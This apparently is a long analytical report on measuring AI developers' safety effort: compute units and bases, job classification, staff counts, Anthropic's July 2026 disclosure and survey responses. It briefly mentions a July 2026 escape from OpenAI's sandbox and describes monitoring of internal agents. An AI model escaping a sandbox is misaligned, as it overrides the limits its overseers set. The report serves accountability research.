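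The MT-Bench result is more certain than the Chatbot Arena result. With 26 models, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 57 to 90 percent for MT-Bench's correlation with capabilities. The range for Chatbot Arena is about 31 to 81 percent, which extends below the researchers' threshold.

Neither figure shows what training on human feedback does to a particular model. The training may prevent harms that these two tests miss, which would make it useful even though the tests measure safety poorly. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Their results are better evidence against accepting a safety score as proof of safety work than against any particular kind of work.

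They also found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would be unrelated to capability. This is a problem for anyone who classifies work by its purpose, because a researcher can sincerely but wrongly expect a project to improve safety separately from capability.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind today's. The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's sandbox shows that greater capability can also create dangers, and a test of which answers people like would probably not detect this one. More recent proposals also offer less hope of separating safety research from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix the two and that regulators will struggle to tell them apart, partly because the companies know much more about the work.

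### How far the total moves

The table below applies the four rules to an imaginary company with 100 units of compute, 16 of which go to the seven activities. The 4 units for safeguard classifiers match Dean and Larsen's example, and the other amounts are invented. Each column shows how many units count as safety.

| Activity | Compute used | By stated purpose | By team | By measured effect | Strict rule |
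|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Monitoring of internal agents | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Information security | about 0 | counts, about 0 | excluded | counts, about 0 | counts, about 0 |
| Automated safety research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
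| Total | 16 | 16 | 4 | 9.2 | 4 |
| Total without classifiers and monitoring | 10 | 10 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |

For the purpose column, we assume the company describes all seven activities as safety, which it could do truthfully. For the team column, we assume safety teams run the interpretability work, the tests and the automated research, while product and security staff run the rest.

The effect column needs measurements that a real checker would rarely have. It deducts a fifth from the three research activities, because the AI Futures Project assumed in one calculation that safety compute advances capabilities as much as spending a fifth of it directly on capabilities would. It counts none of the human feedback training as safety, which is a harsh application of the Safetywashing results. If half of that training improved safety separately from capability, the column's total would rise from 9.2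 to 12.2.

The strict column uses the literal meaning of "any". Interpretability, testing and automated research can all produce results useful for capabilities, and monitoring helps agents carry out capabilities work, so only the classifiers and information security remain. If a checker followed Dean and Larsen's milder wording and ignored minimal side effects, the three research activities might count again, which would double the total to 8.

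A company that had promised 10 percent of its compute to safety would have kept its promise under the purpose rule and broken it under the other three. The team rule and the strict rule both give 4 units, but one counts three kinds of research and the other counts classifiers, so two checkers could report the same total with no projects in common.

The last row matters for pledges of "safety research" specifically, because classifiers and monitoring protect models already in use. Leaving them out brings the strict total to zero. In their example, when Dean and Larsen shift compute away from capabilities, classifiers rise from 4 to 11 percent of the company's compute, and so does R&D without capability benefits. Counting classifiers as safety work could then double the company's safety share, from 11 to 22 percent.

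### Penalising useful work or inviting relabelling

Strict rules can push a company towards less useful research. Suppose its engineers develop a training method that makes a model more honest and better at its job. Other developers would probably adopt the method voluntarily because it improves their products, so it could make many models safer. Under a strict rule, the company would get no credit for this work but full credit for a project whose results nobody applies, so managers trying to reach a target would have a reason to move compute to that project. Monitoring is perhaps the worst case, since a company that cut its monitoring to free up resources for such a project would raise its safety total under the strict rule while making its agents more dangerous.

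The objection to loose rules is that they allow relabelling, where a company moves existing work into the safety category without changing it. Nearly everything a frontier developer does has some connection to safety. The company in the table could double its total under the team rule, from 4 to 8, by transferring the engineers who run the classifiers to a safety team. Dean and Larsen warn that companies can misclassify capabilities compute without explicit deception, and staff who know the target will probably tend to resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour.

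Safety work can also advance capabilities a lot compared with the capabilities work a regulator still allows. The AI Futures Project considered a rule that would have a company spend 70 percent of its compute on customers, 25 percent on safety and 5 percent on capabilities. It assumed the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them, which doubles the effective capabilities effort. Gan, an economist who models how a developer divides its compute, finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research works. The exception is when safety work also advances capabilities, because this changes what is given up under the rule. Both results depend on assumed numbers, but they explain why people who want to slow AI down prefer strict definitions of safety work.

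Someone checking a pledge does not need to choose between the strict rule and the purpose rule. The strict rule gives a low estimate of safety work and the purpose rule gives a high one. If both estimates are above the target, or both are below it, the verdict is clear. The checker only has to confirm that the work counted under the strict rule is safety work and not product development.

For the imaginary company, these estimates are 4 and 16 percent. Even with every usage log, an auditor could not determine whether it had kept a promise of 10 percent, because that depends on what "safety" means. The company could have settled this in advance by publishing its definition with the pledge. It can still help afterwards by reporting mixed-purpose work on a separate line, so that readers can include or exclude it. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its R&D compute also depends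 on how it chose to treat such work.

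## Measuring the compute that goes to safety

A developer that has settled which projects count as safety can still report their share of its compute in several ways. It has to choose a unit, a period, and the total against which to measure the share. It also has to assign each job to a purpose and decide how to count chips that sat idle or served several users. Two honest people working from the same logs can easily arrive at shares that differ by a factor of two or three.

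### The unit

GPU-hours are the simplest unit, since job-scheduling software records which chips each job used and for how long. But an hour on an old chip provides much less computation than an hour on a new one. Epoch AI adjusts for this by dividing each chip's advertised speed by that of an H100, which can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An Nvidia GB200 then counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66.

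Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s and 100,000 GB200s, and its safety researchers have 20,000 of the H100s. The table uses Epoch AI's power figures and rental prices from August 2025 ($1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200).

| Unit | Whole fleet | Safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, or GPU-hours per hour | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| Electrical power | 354 MW | 29 MW | 8.2% |
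| H100-equivalents | 353,000 | 20,000 | 5.7% |
| Rental cost per hour | $460,000 | $26,000 | 5.7% |

A company that hands its older chips to the safety team looks almost twice as generous in GPU-hours as in H100-equivalents.

The last two rows agree because rental prices in 2025 happened to follow performance closely, but the two units diverge over time. Renting an H100 for a year cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024, so a pledge of a fixed sum would have paid for more chips in the second year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU-hour prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which would have cut the number of chips a fixed sum could rent by nearly a quarter.

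A dollar also buys different amounts of compute at different companies. Epoch AI thinks Google probably pays less than $1 for an H100-equivalent hour, because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. A company that owns its chips spreads their cost over several years as depreciation, while one that rents them pays rental fees. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, does both. Its listing documents report depreciation on GPUs separately but combine cloud rental with other infrastructure costs, so a reader can't work out what it spent on compute.

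The choice of unit can change how large one developer seems relative to another. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute. At the end of the year it had about 74 percent as much electrical capacity and, by Epoch AI's estimates, 68 percent as many H100-equivalents. Spending may show a wider gap because Anthropic's chips are cheaper or because it added most of its capacity late in the year. The power figure may also be wrong, since it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor.

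Counting arithmetic operations raises a different problem, because chips rarely run at full speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to money with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu mostly assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. On those assumptions, a training run of 10^25 operations on H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, would cost $12 million to $56 million. A checker should therefore avoid converting between GPU-hours and operations without the company's own utilisation figures.

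Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final training runs, since researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs. If safety experiments achieve 10 percent of peak speed and everything else achieves 30 percent, a safety team with 6 percent of the GPU-hours would perform only 2.1 percent of the operations. Counting operations would therefore understate the share of GPU-hours the company gave to safety.

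H100-equivalent hours are probably the best unit for most pledges, because they reflect what the company gave up, adjust for old chips, and don't change with rental prices. They are still crude, because they ignore memory and the speed of connections between chips. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but is worse on both, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their chip-conversion ratios with their results, which would at least let readers substitute their own.

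### The base

"Training compute" is the most misleading base for a pledge. People often divide a developer's compute into training and inference, so the term can mean everything that isn't used to serve customers, or only the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only around $500 million went to those final runs. The rest paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. If OpenAI had promised safety 20 percent of its "training compute" that year, the promise would have been worth $1 billion under the first meaning and $100 million under the second.

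As at OpenAI, final training runs took up a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed that spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and both publish most of their models. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the models' final training runs and compared it with spending over a year that began and ended one quarter earlier, since companies pay for the work before a model comes out. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a large part of it comes from one video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Even at the top of that range, final runs would make up slightly less than half of MiniMax's R&D compute spending.

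The other common bases are R&D compute and all compute, and the gap between them changes with a company's product sales. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, but its share of the total fell from roughly three quarters to half. If OpenAI had given safety 6 percent of R&D compute in both years, safety spending would have grown from $300 million to $480 million, but its share of all compute would have fallen from 4.4 to 2.9 percent.

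### One disclosure, several shares

Dean and Larsen's made-up disclosure shows how much the choice of base and the treatment of classifiers can together change the share of compute counted as safety. The company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities R&D, 4 percent on other R&D (again assumed to be all safety research) and 4 percent on safeguard classifiers.

| What counts as safety | Base | Safety share |
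|---|---|---|
| Other R&D (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other R&D (4) | All R&D (68) | 5.9% |
| Other R&D and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Other R&D and classifiers (8) | All R&D and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |

The highest share is almost three times the lowest. If the company adds classifiers to its safety total, it should also add them to the base. Dividing 8 by 68 would give 11.8 percent, but that would count the classifiers in the 8 and leave them out of the 68.

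Dean and Larsen's headline figure for capabilities is 66 percent because they add to the original 64 percent the 2 percentage points of customer compute that feed back into training. Adding those points to the R&D base too lowers the safety share from 5.9 to 5.7 percent.

A company can raise safety's share of R&D without doing any more safety work. If this company moved 28 percent of its compute from capabilities R&D to customers, R&D would fall to 40 percent of its compute and safety's share of R&D would rise to 10 percent. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities work drops to 20 percent of compute and other R&D grows from 4 percent to 11. Other R&D not quite triples as a share of all compute, but its share of R&D rises from about 6 percent to more than a third, because capabilities work also shrinks.

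Someone who wants to slow AI development may welcome that result, since it means less capabilities work. For a pledge to fund safety research, total compute is the safer base for the percentage, because the company can't shrink it by selling more. But if a company's products suddenly become popular, its safety share will drop even if it doesn't cut its safety compute. A promise of both a share of R&D compute and a minimum number of H100-equivalents would avoid both problems.

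### Estimating the base from outside

Outsiders who want to check a claimed share need an independent estimate of the base. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts with the 1,900 megawatts of capacity that the company reported for the end of 2025. From there it takes four steps:

1. It adjusts for rounding, for possible errors in OpenAI's own number, and for a small chance that the number includes cooling and other overheads. The result is about 1,950 megawatts of computing equipment, with a range of 1,441 to 2,291.
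2. It assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year resemble the mix that Nvidia sold, allowing a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
3. It divides each chip type's share of the power by the power one chip needs, including its part of the server and network. This is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 for a GB200.
4. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents and adds them up, which gives 1.74 million.

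The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix. A megawatt can power about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s that do the work of 1,210 H100s. If OpenAI's fleet were newer than Nvidia's average, the true total would be higher than the estimate.

Epoch AI also made an estimate by dividing reported spending on cloud compute by the price of a GPU-hour. This gave 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the result from the power method, but about 30 percent more than the power method for the end of 2024. Epoch AI prefers the power method because a year's spending is a poor guide to how many chips the company was renting in December. Since the two methods use different inputs, their agreement for 2025 is decent evidence that the total is roughly right.

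The estimate for Google DeepMind involves more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, which comes to 46 percent of the running compute, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. That share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

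None of these methods can find the safety portion, because safety experiments use the same chips, in the same buildings, as everything else.

### Assigning jobs to purposes

Job logs are needed to work out how much compute goes to safety. Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of all its GPU-hours, with an entry for every workload. The entry for an R&D job would list its owner, the type of chip and the time window, and link to the code and datasets. Entries for inference would show which model ran, how many tokens (pieces of text) it processed, and whether the output was later used in training. The company would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the entries.

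Even a good log leaves the purpose of some jobs unclear. One invented entry in the example log is an R&D job that used 12,400 GPU-hours on GB200s, about 31,000 H100-equivalent hours, to run an evaluation script on a set of reinforcement-learning environments. The script could be testing whether a model deceives its users or whether it has become better at programming. To find out, a reviewer would have to open the code, and might still need to ask the job's owner what the results were for.

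The owner's name will also become less informative as AI systems start more of the jobs. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A safety researcher's agent might launch hundreds of experiments, some of which might help a capabilities team. Dean and Larsen's log would record which agent started a job and which jobs and agents it started in turn, so a reviewer could follow the chain back to a person.

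A company needs a rule for counting jobs that serve several purposes. Suppose it has ten equally large jobs, and 60 percent of the value of each is to safety. If it assigns each job to its main purpose, it will report all ten as safety work. If it splits them in proportion, it will report the equivalent of six. If the share were 40 percent instead, the main-purpose rule would give zero and the proportional rule would give four. The proportional result changes less abruptly, but the percentages are matters of judgment, and a company can raise them all a little. Dean and Larsen would assign every mixed job to capabilities, which at least leaves no percentages to inflate.

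Safety teams usually study models that the company trained to sell, so it is unclear how much of the training cost should count as safety spending. If a safety team runs a fifth of the experiments done on a model after training, an accountant might charge the team a fifth of the training cost. For a model whose final run cost $500 million, this would add $100 million to the safety total without giving safety researchers any more compute. It seems better to count only the compute that safety projects used themselves, including the compute used to train models specially for their experiments.

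Reviewers can classify the largest jobs first and stop when the remaining jobs together use too little compute to change the verdict. Westover and Sheffield take a similar shortcut when they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. If a company promised 10 percent of the base to safety and reviewers count 12 percent, with unclear jobs making up 1 percentage point of that 12, the company kept its promise even if none of the unclear jobs were safety work.

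The logs should also account for all of the fleet's GPU-hours. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours available in two weeks. If the entries sum to 30 million, the other 3.6 million were either idle or missing from the database. Missing jobs matter even if none of them was a safety job, because omitting capabilities work shrinks the total and so raises the safety share. For the same reason, each GPU-hour should appear only once. An evaluation that a safety team runs through the company's internal model service could otherwise be counted under both R&D and inference.

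### Idle and shared capacity

Dean and Larsen count three kinds of capacity as idle: spare chips kept ready in case others fail, chips that are down, and new racks that nobody has started using. In their example, 7 percent of capacity is idle, and leaving it out of the base raises the safety share only from 4 to 4.3 percent. The share changes much more if the company credits idle chips to a team. If the company had reserved all of the idle chips for safety researchers who never used them, it could report 11 percent.

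Whether reserved chips should count depends on the promise. A company that pledged to "make available" a number of chips has delivered them once researchers can use them at any time, but one that pledged compute "for" a research programme has a weaker case if the chips sat unused. It would help to report both the compute reserved and the compute used, because a large gap between them is worth looking into. The safety team may be too small for its allocation, or it may have got the chips too late to plan around them.

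The opposite case also occurs in shared clusters, where a team can run jobs on spare chips until someone with a higher priority needs them. These GPU-hours belong in the total. But they are worth less to a long experiment if it loses its chips during every product launch than the same number of hours on chips the team can rely on, and a single total doesn't show this difference.

Epoch AI's public estimates include all the chips a developer has available, whether or not they are in use. A checker who divides logged safety hours by Epoch AI's total will therefore get a lower share than the company gets by dividing them by the hours it used. Dividing by all the chips the company owns lowers the share further, because some of them are not yet installed. If a company's fleet grows fourfold a year and new chips take three months to install, it owns about 41 percent more chips than it has installed.

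Counting or excluding the chips that cloud partners use to run a developer's models causes larger differences. Anthropic pays for these chips and counts the full revenue, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's compute, where they made up roughly 10 percent of the total in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's chips and before 2026 booked only a fifth of the revenue, so Epoch AI excludes them from OpenAI's compute. Two companies that did the same amount of safety work and served the same number of customers could therefore report different shares of compute for safety because their cloud contracts differ.

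When a lab is part of a larger company, its safety compute can be measured as a share of the lab's compute or of the parent company's. If Google DeepMind used 50,000 H100-equivalents for safety, that would be 3.2 percent of DeepMind's estimated compute but 1.5 percent of all the compute Google was running. Using the lab's compute gives a fairer comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't run a search engine. But the parent's compute may be the right base if the parent made the pledge.

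Developers can also rent chips from each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Anyone who estimates xAI's compute from the size of its buildings now has to subtract those chips from xAI's total and add them to Anthropic's, or the estimated share of compute that goes to safety will be wrong for both companies.

### The period

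Measuring over a short period can mislead because big training runs crowd out other work for weeks at a time. For example, if final training runs take up half of a company's R&D fleet for ten weeks of the year, and the fleet's size stays constant, the runs use 9.6 percent of the year's R&D compute, which is Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI in 2024. If safety normally gets 6 percent of the fleet but loses half of that during the runs, its share for the year is 5.4 percent. A checker would find 3 percent during a training run and 6 percent at any other time.

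A company that chooses which week to report can choose one when safety's share of compute was unusually high. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks, which would make this harder and would let readers see when the share drops. An annual figure has to weight each report by the total compute it covers. If a company's fleet doubles from the first half of the year to the second while safety's share falls from 10 to 4 percent, the average of the two shares is 7 percent. But safety got only 6 percent of the year's compute, because the lower share applied to twice as many chips.

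Dividing a year's usage by the size of the fleet at year-end can also mislead when a company is growing. OpenAI's fleet grew from just under 400,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025. If it grew steadily, it averaged around 900,000 over the year. A safety team that used 50,000 throughout the year would have had 5.6 percent of the average fleet but only 2.9 percent of the year-end fleet. Most public estimates are for the end of a year, so a critic who divides by them will tend to understate the safety share of a company growing this fast by about half.

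### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic made all of these choices when it published its measurements in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the 6 percent estimate is a share of the company's AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July. If R&D took half of Anthropic's total compute that week, safety work used about 3 percent of the total. If R&D took 68 percent, as in Dean and Larsen's example, safety work used about 4 percent.

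Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the company added about 480,000 in the first half of 2026 from Colossus 1 and an Amazon site in Indiana alone. If half of that total went to R&D, 6 percent of the R&D share would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Running them for a week would cost about $17 million at $2 an hour each. The true figures could easily be half or twice as large, since nobody outside the company knows the size of its fleet or the share used for R&D in July.

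The disclosure also contains a 12 percent figure that has been read in two ways. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D, meaning research in which AI systems do much of the work, made up about 12 percent of R&D compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work. Others read it as safety's share of the compute used within AI-driven R&D. That would be twice safety's share of R&D compute in general, an encouraging sign if most research is about to become automated. It would be a mistake to quote 12 percent as Anthropic's safety share without checking which the company meant, and even on the more favourable reading it would cover only part of the R&D.

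The 6 percent figure depends heavily on what Anthropic's staff decided to count. If they put mixed-purpose work under capabilities, as Dean and Larsen would, then 6 percent is a low estimate. If such work took another 10 percent of R&D compute, for example, the company could have reported 16 percent from the same logs. The figure presumably excludes safeguard classifiers that screen customers' requests, because they run alongside inference and not R&D.

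Monitoring of internal agents could be counted as safety work or not, and it can use a significant amount of compute. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, and its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002 percent of them. Another system checks finished work and flags around 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. OpenAI estimated that its own monitoring takes 20 percent as much compute as the agents it monitors. At that rate, monitoring agents that use a tenth of R&D compute would take 2 percent of R&D compute, a third as much as all the safety work that Anthropic reported.

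A single week can't show a trend and may not have been typical. Anthropic did the classifying itself, although it says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor these measurements. It also expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together. The figure covers only compute, and Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less of it than frontier training does. That caution is fair, but it also suits a company with a low number, and staff figures would be needed to test it.

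Despite these faults, the number is more useful than most of what developers say about safety. It has a base and a date, so repeating the measurement on the same terms would show whether the share had changed. Wheatley reported that Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could make the same measurements.

### What is known about other developers

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) cover total compute and do not separate out safety. They can still be useful if one of these companies, or a former employee, discloses how many chips go to safety. The table shows the estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

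| Developer | Estimate | 90 percent range | One percent of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 17,400 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 15,800 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 11,900 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 10,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 6,400 |

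Suppose a leaked document showed that a developer's safety teams had 20,000 H100-equivalents at that time. At SpaceXAI this would be 2.5 to 3.4 percent of the total, which is precise enough to test most pledges. At Meta it would be 1.2 to 3.3 percent. The SpaceXAI range is narrower because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centres, and SpaceX has given specific figures for them. Meta does not say how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at between a third and four fifths.

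These totals are also a year old. At fourfold annual growth, a fleet grows about 40 percent in three months, so a checker should compare a claim about safety compute with an estimate for the same date or adjust for the growth between the two dates.

### When the share falls but the compute grows

Because fleets grow so quickly, a company can cut safety's share of compute and still give safety researchers more of it. If a fleet's compute quadrupled in a year while safety's share fell from 10 to 4 percent, safety researchers would have 1.6 times as much compute as before (4 × 4/10). They would lose compute only if the share fell below 2.5 percent.

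OpenAI's growth makes the effect extreme. Twenty percent of its fleet at the end of 2023 was about 20,600 H100-equivalents, and 2 percent of its fleet at the end of 2025 was about 34,800. A company that went from the first figure to the second would have increased its safety compute by 69 percent while cutting safety's share of the fleet by nine tenths.

Whether a team's share of compute or its absolute amount matters more depends on how much compute its experiments need. Many safety questions can be studied on small models, and a team doing so can run 69 percent more experiments with 69 percent more compute, whatever the rest of the company does. Other work, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or trying to train a deceptive version of the company's best system, has to use the newest models. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier training runs grows by a factor of four to five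 a year, about as fast as OpenAI's fleet. If the compute needed per experiment grows as fast as the fleet, a team whose share has fallen from 20 to 2 percent can run only a tenth as many of these experiments, even with more chips than before.

Another argument for looking at safety's share of compute doesn't depend on the cost of experiments. If more compute speeds up capabilities research, safety researchers have less time to solve each problem before a more capable model arrives, so they may fall further behind even as their own compute grows. This is a reason to want a large share, but whether a company kept its word depends on what it promised. If it promised a percentage of its current compute, the safety team's compute has to keep pace with the company's total, whereas a promise of a fixed number of chips can be kept even if they become a tiny part of the fleet.

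## Counting safety staff and safety spending

Anthropic reported that safety research used 6 percent of its R&D compute in July. If Anthropic is right that this research needs relatively little compute, safety's share of its researchers should be larger than 6 percent. If 15 percent of the researchers worked on safety, each would use a little over a third as much compute as a colleague working on something else. If only 3 percent did, each would use about twice as much as a colleague, and the small compute share would need another explanation. Anthropic does not appear to have published the staff figure. A payroll is simpler than a log of GPU-hours, but someone still has to decide which of the people on it work on safety.

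### Who counts as safety staff

A hypothetical company has 1,000 technical staff (researchers and engineers). Its safety team has 40 people, 10 of whom spend half their time helping with product launches. Another 100 engineers train models and spend a tenth of their time testing them for dangerous behaviour. Twenty-five people have "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles.

| How the company counts | Safety staff | Share of technical staff |
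|---|---|---|
| Job title | 25 | 2.5% |
| Team | 40 | 4% |
| Working time, in full-time equivalents | 45 | 4.5% |
| Anyone who does some safety work | 140 | 14% |

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the working time of one full-time employee. Someone who works four days a week and spends half of that time on safety counts as 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 FTE. In the example, 30 people work only on safety, 10 spend half their time on it and 100 spend a tenth, so the total is 30 + 5 + 10 = 45 FTE.

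Job titles are the least useful guide, because some AI companies call nearly all their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". Counts based on teams are easy to check. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) come closest to measuring the work, but calculating them without records of how people spend their time requires guesswork. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of people working in the field, the author guessed what fraction of the staff at non-technical organisations worked on safety, and acknowledged that some of the guesses may have been too high.

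Staff figures, like compute figures, depend on the base and the date. The company's 40-person team is 4 percent of its technical staff, but if the company has 4,000 employees, the team is 1 percent of its workforce. If the team grew steadily from 20 people to 60 over a year, it did about 40 person-years of work, but the company could truthfully say at the end of that year that it had 60 safety researchers.

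### How a reorganisation changes the count

Now suppose the company moves a 60-person abuse-prevention team, which stops spammers and fraudsters from using its models, under the head of safety. Counted by team, safety staff rise from 40 to 100, and their share of the 1,000 technical staff rises from 4 to 10 percent, although nobody's work has changed. If the company had not previously counted the 60 as technical staff, the technical total would also rise, to 1,060, and the safety share would be 9.4 percent.

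The company may have had good reasons for the move, and abuse prevention is safety work under some definitions. The new figure is misleading only when someone compares it with last year's 4 percent, or with a pledge the company made under the old structure. A checker can correct for this by applying the new structure to last year's staff, which gives 10 percent in both years. The checker can also ask how many of the 60 additional people were new hires rather than transfers.

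### What developers say when asked

The Future of Life Institute has asked developers about their technical safety teams in at least three rounds of its survey. It asks them to count each person once, under their main team. This rule prevents double counting but leaves out engineers on other teams who do some safety testing, so the imaginary company would answer 40.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
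|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General description, no number | Seven research areas, no number | Eight research areas, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey returned | Named teams, no number | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey returned | No answer to this question | No answer to this question |
| Meta | No survey returned | No survey answers | Named teams, no number |
| xAI | Three, plus one | No answer to this question | No survey returned |
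| Z.ai | Declined as confidential | 20 to 30, across three teams | "10+", in one team |

DeepSeek returned no survey in July 2025 either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). In the latest round, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

xAI's answer, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), is the most precise that any developer has given. Three people worked on a mixture of long-term research and product work, such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards, and one more worked only on product safety. The number of FTEs on long-term research was therefore probably below three. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team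 at xAI. However, the company had not answered that survey, so the four people may still have been there.

Z.ai's two safety staff figures don't establish whether the number rose or fell, because they cover different teams. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) lists 20 to 30 people across Z.ai's evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and post-training is the stage of development that makes a model useful as well as safe. The later figure, "10+", covered only a "Safety Center". The apparent drop of half or more may reflect staff cuts, or Z.ai may have left out the post-training team. Since "10+" has no upper limit, the staff may even have grown.

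Only Z.ai and xAI have ever given a number, and both received low overall grades in the 2026 index (D- and F, respectively), so the companies that withhold numbers do not necessarily have the smallest teams. The institute lets companies skip survey questions, tells them not to share confidential information, and warns them that it will publish their answers. A company that considers its team sizes a trade secret is therefore following the instructions when it leaves them out. Without numbers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, nobody can use the survey to check any staffing pledge by those companies.

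### Measuring researchers' time

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and the consequences. One is how researchers divide their time. Software would record the hours each researcher spends on activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing the output of AI tools, possibly using an AI system to classify what is on the screen. The company would then report the mean and median share of time for each activity.

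These categories describe what people do but not why. To check a safety pledge, a company would have to assign each block of time to a project and classify the project, as it would for a GPU job.

It would also have to report the mean share of time spent on safety, because the median would be useless. Most technical staff at the imaginary company do no safety work, so the median is zero, and it would still be zero if the company doubled its safety team. The mean is 4.5 percent, the same as the FTE share.

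Chan and colleagues rate time tracking as moderately feasible. Software can't record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on a walk, and employees may object to having their screens watched. A headcount by team is easier to produce because personnel departments already have the records. However, Chan and colleagues rate headcount and salary data as more commercially sensitive than time data, partly because publishing salaries could cause trouble among staff. A breakdown of time by project would probably be more sensitive than the broad categories they had in mind, because it could reveal to competitors what a company is working on.

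A sample of researchers' time may be enough to check a pledge. A company could ask every researcher to record which projects they work on during one randomly chosen week each quarter. This would be less intrusive than constant tracking and would capture most of the part-time safety work that a count of safety team members misses.

### What company accounts show

US companies usually sort their operating costs by function, such as cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. The R&D line combines researchers' pay with the cost of the compute they use. Accounting rules require this split because investors want to know how much a company spends on future products and how much on serving today's customers. Whether an experiment was about safety makes no difference to the company's profit, and the rules don't require companies to report it.

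Even if a developer reported its safety spending within the R&D line, the figure would miss some safety work. Running safeguard classifiers for customers probably counts as cost of revenue, and policy staff often come under administration. Political spending is harder to classify. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI guardrails, and a broad definition of safety spending could include that donation.

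Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, describes the company's legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, but this duty does not require it to spend any particular amount on safety.

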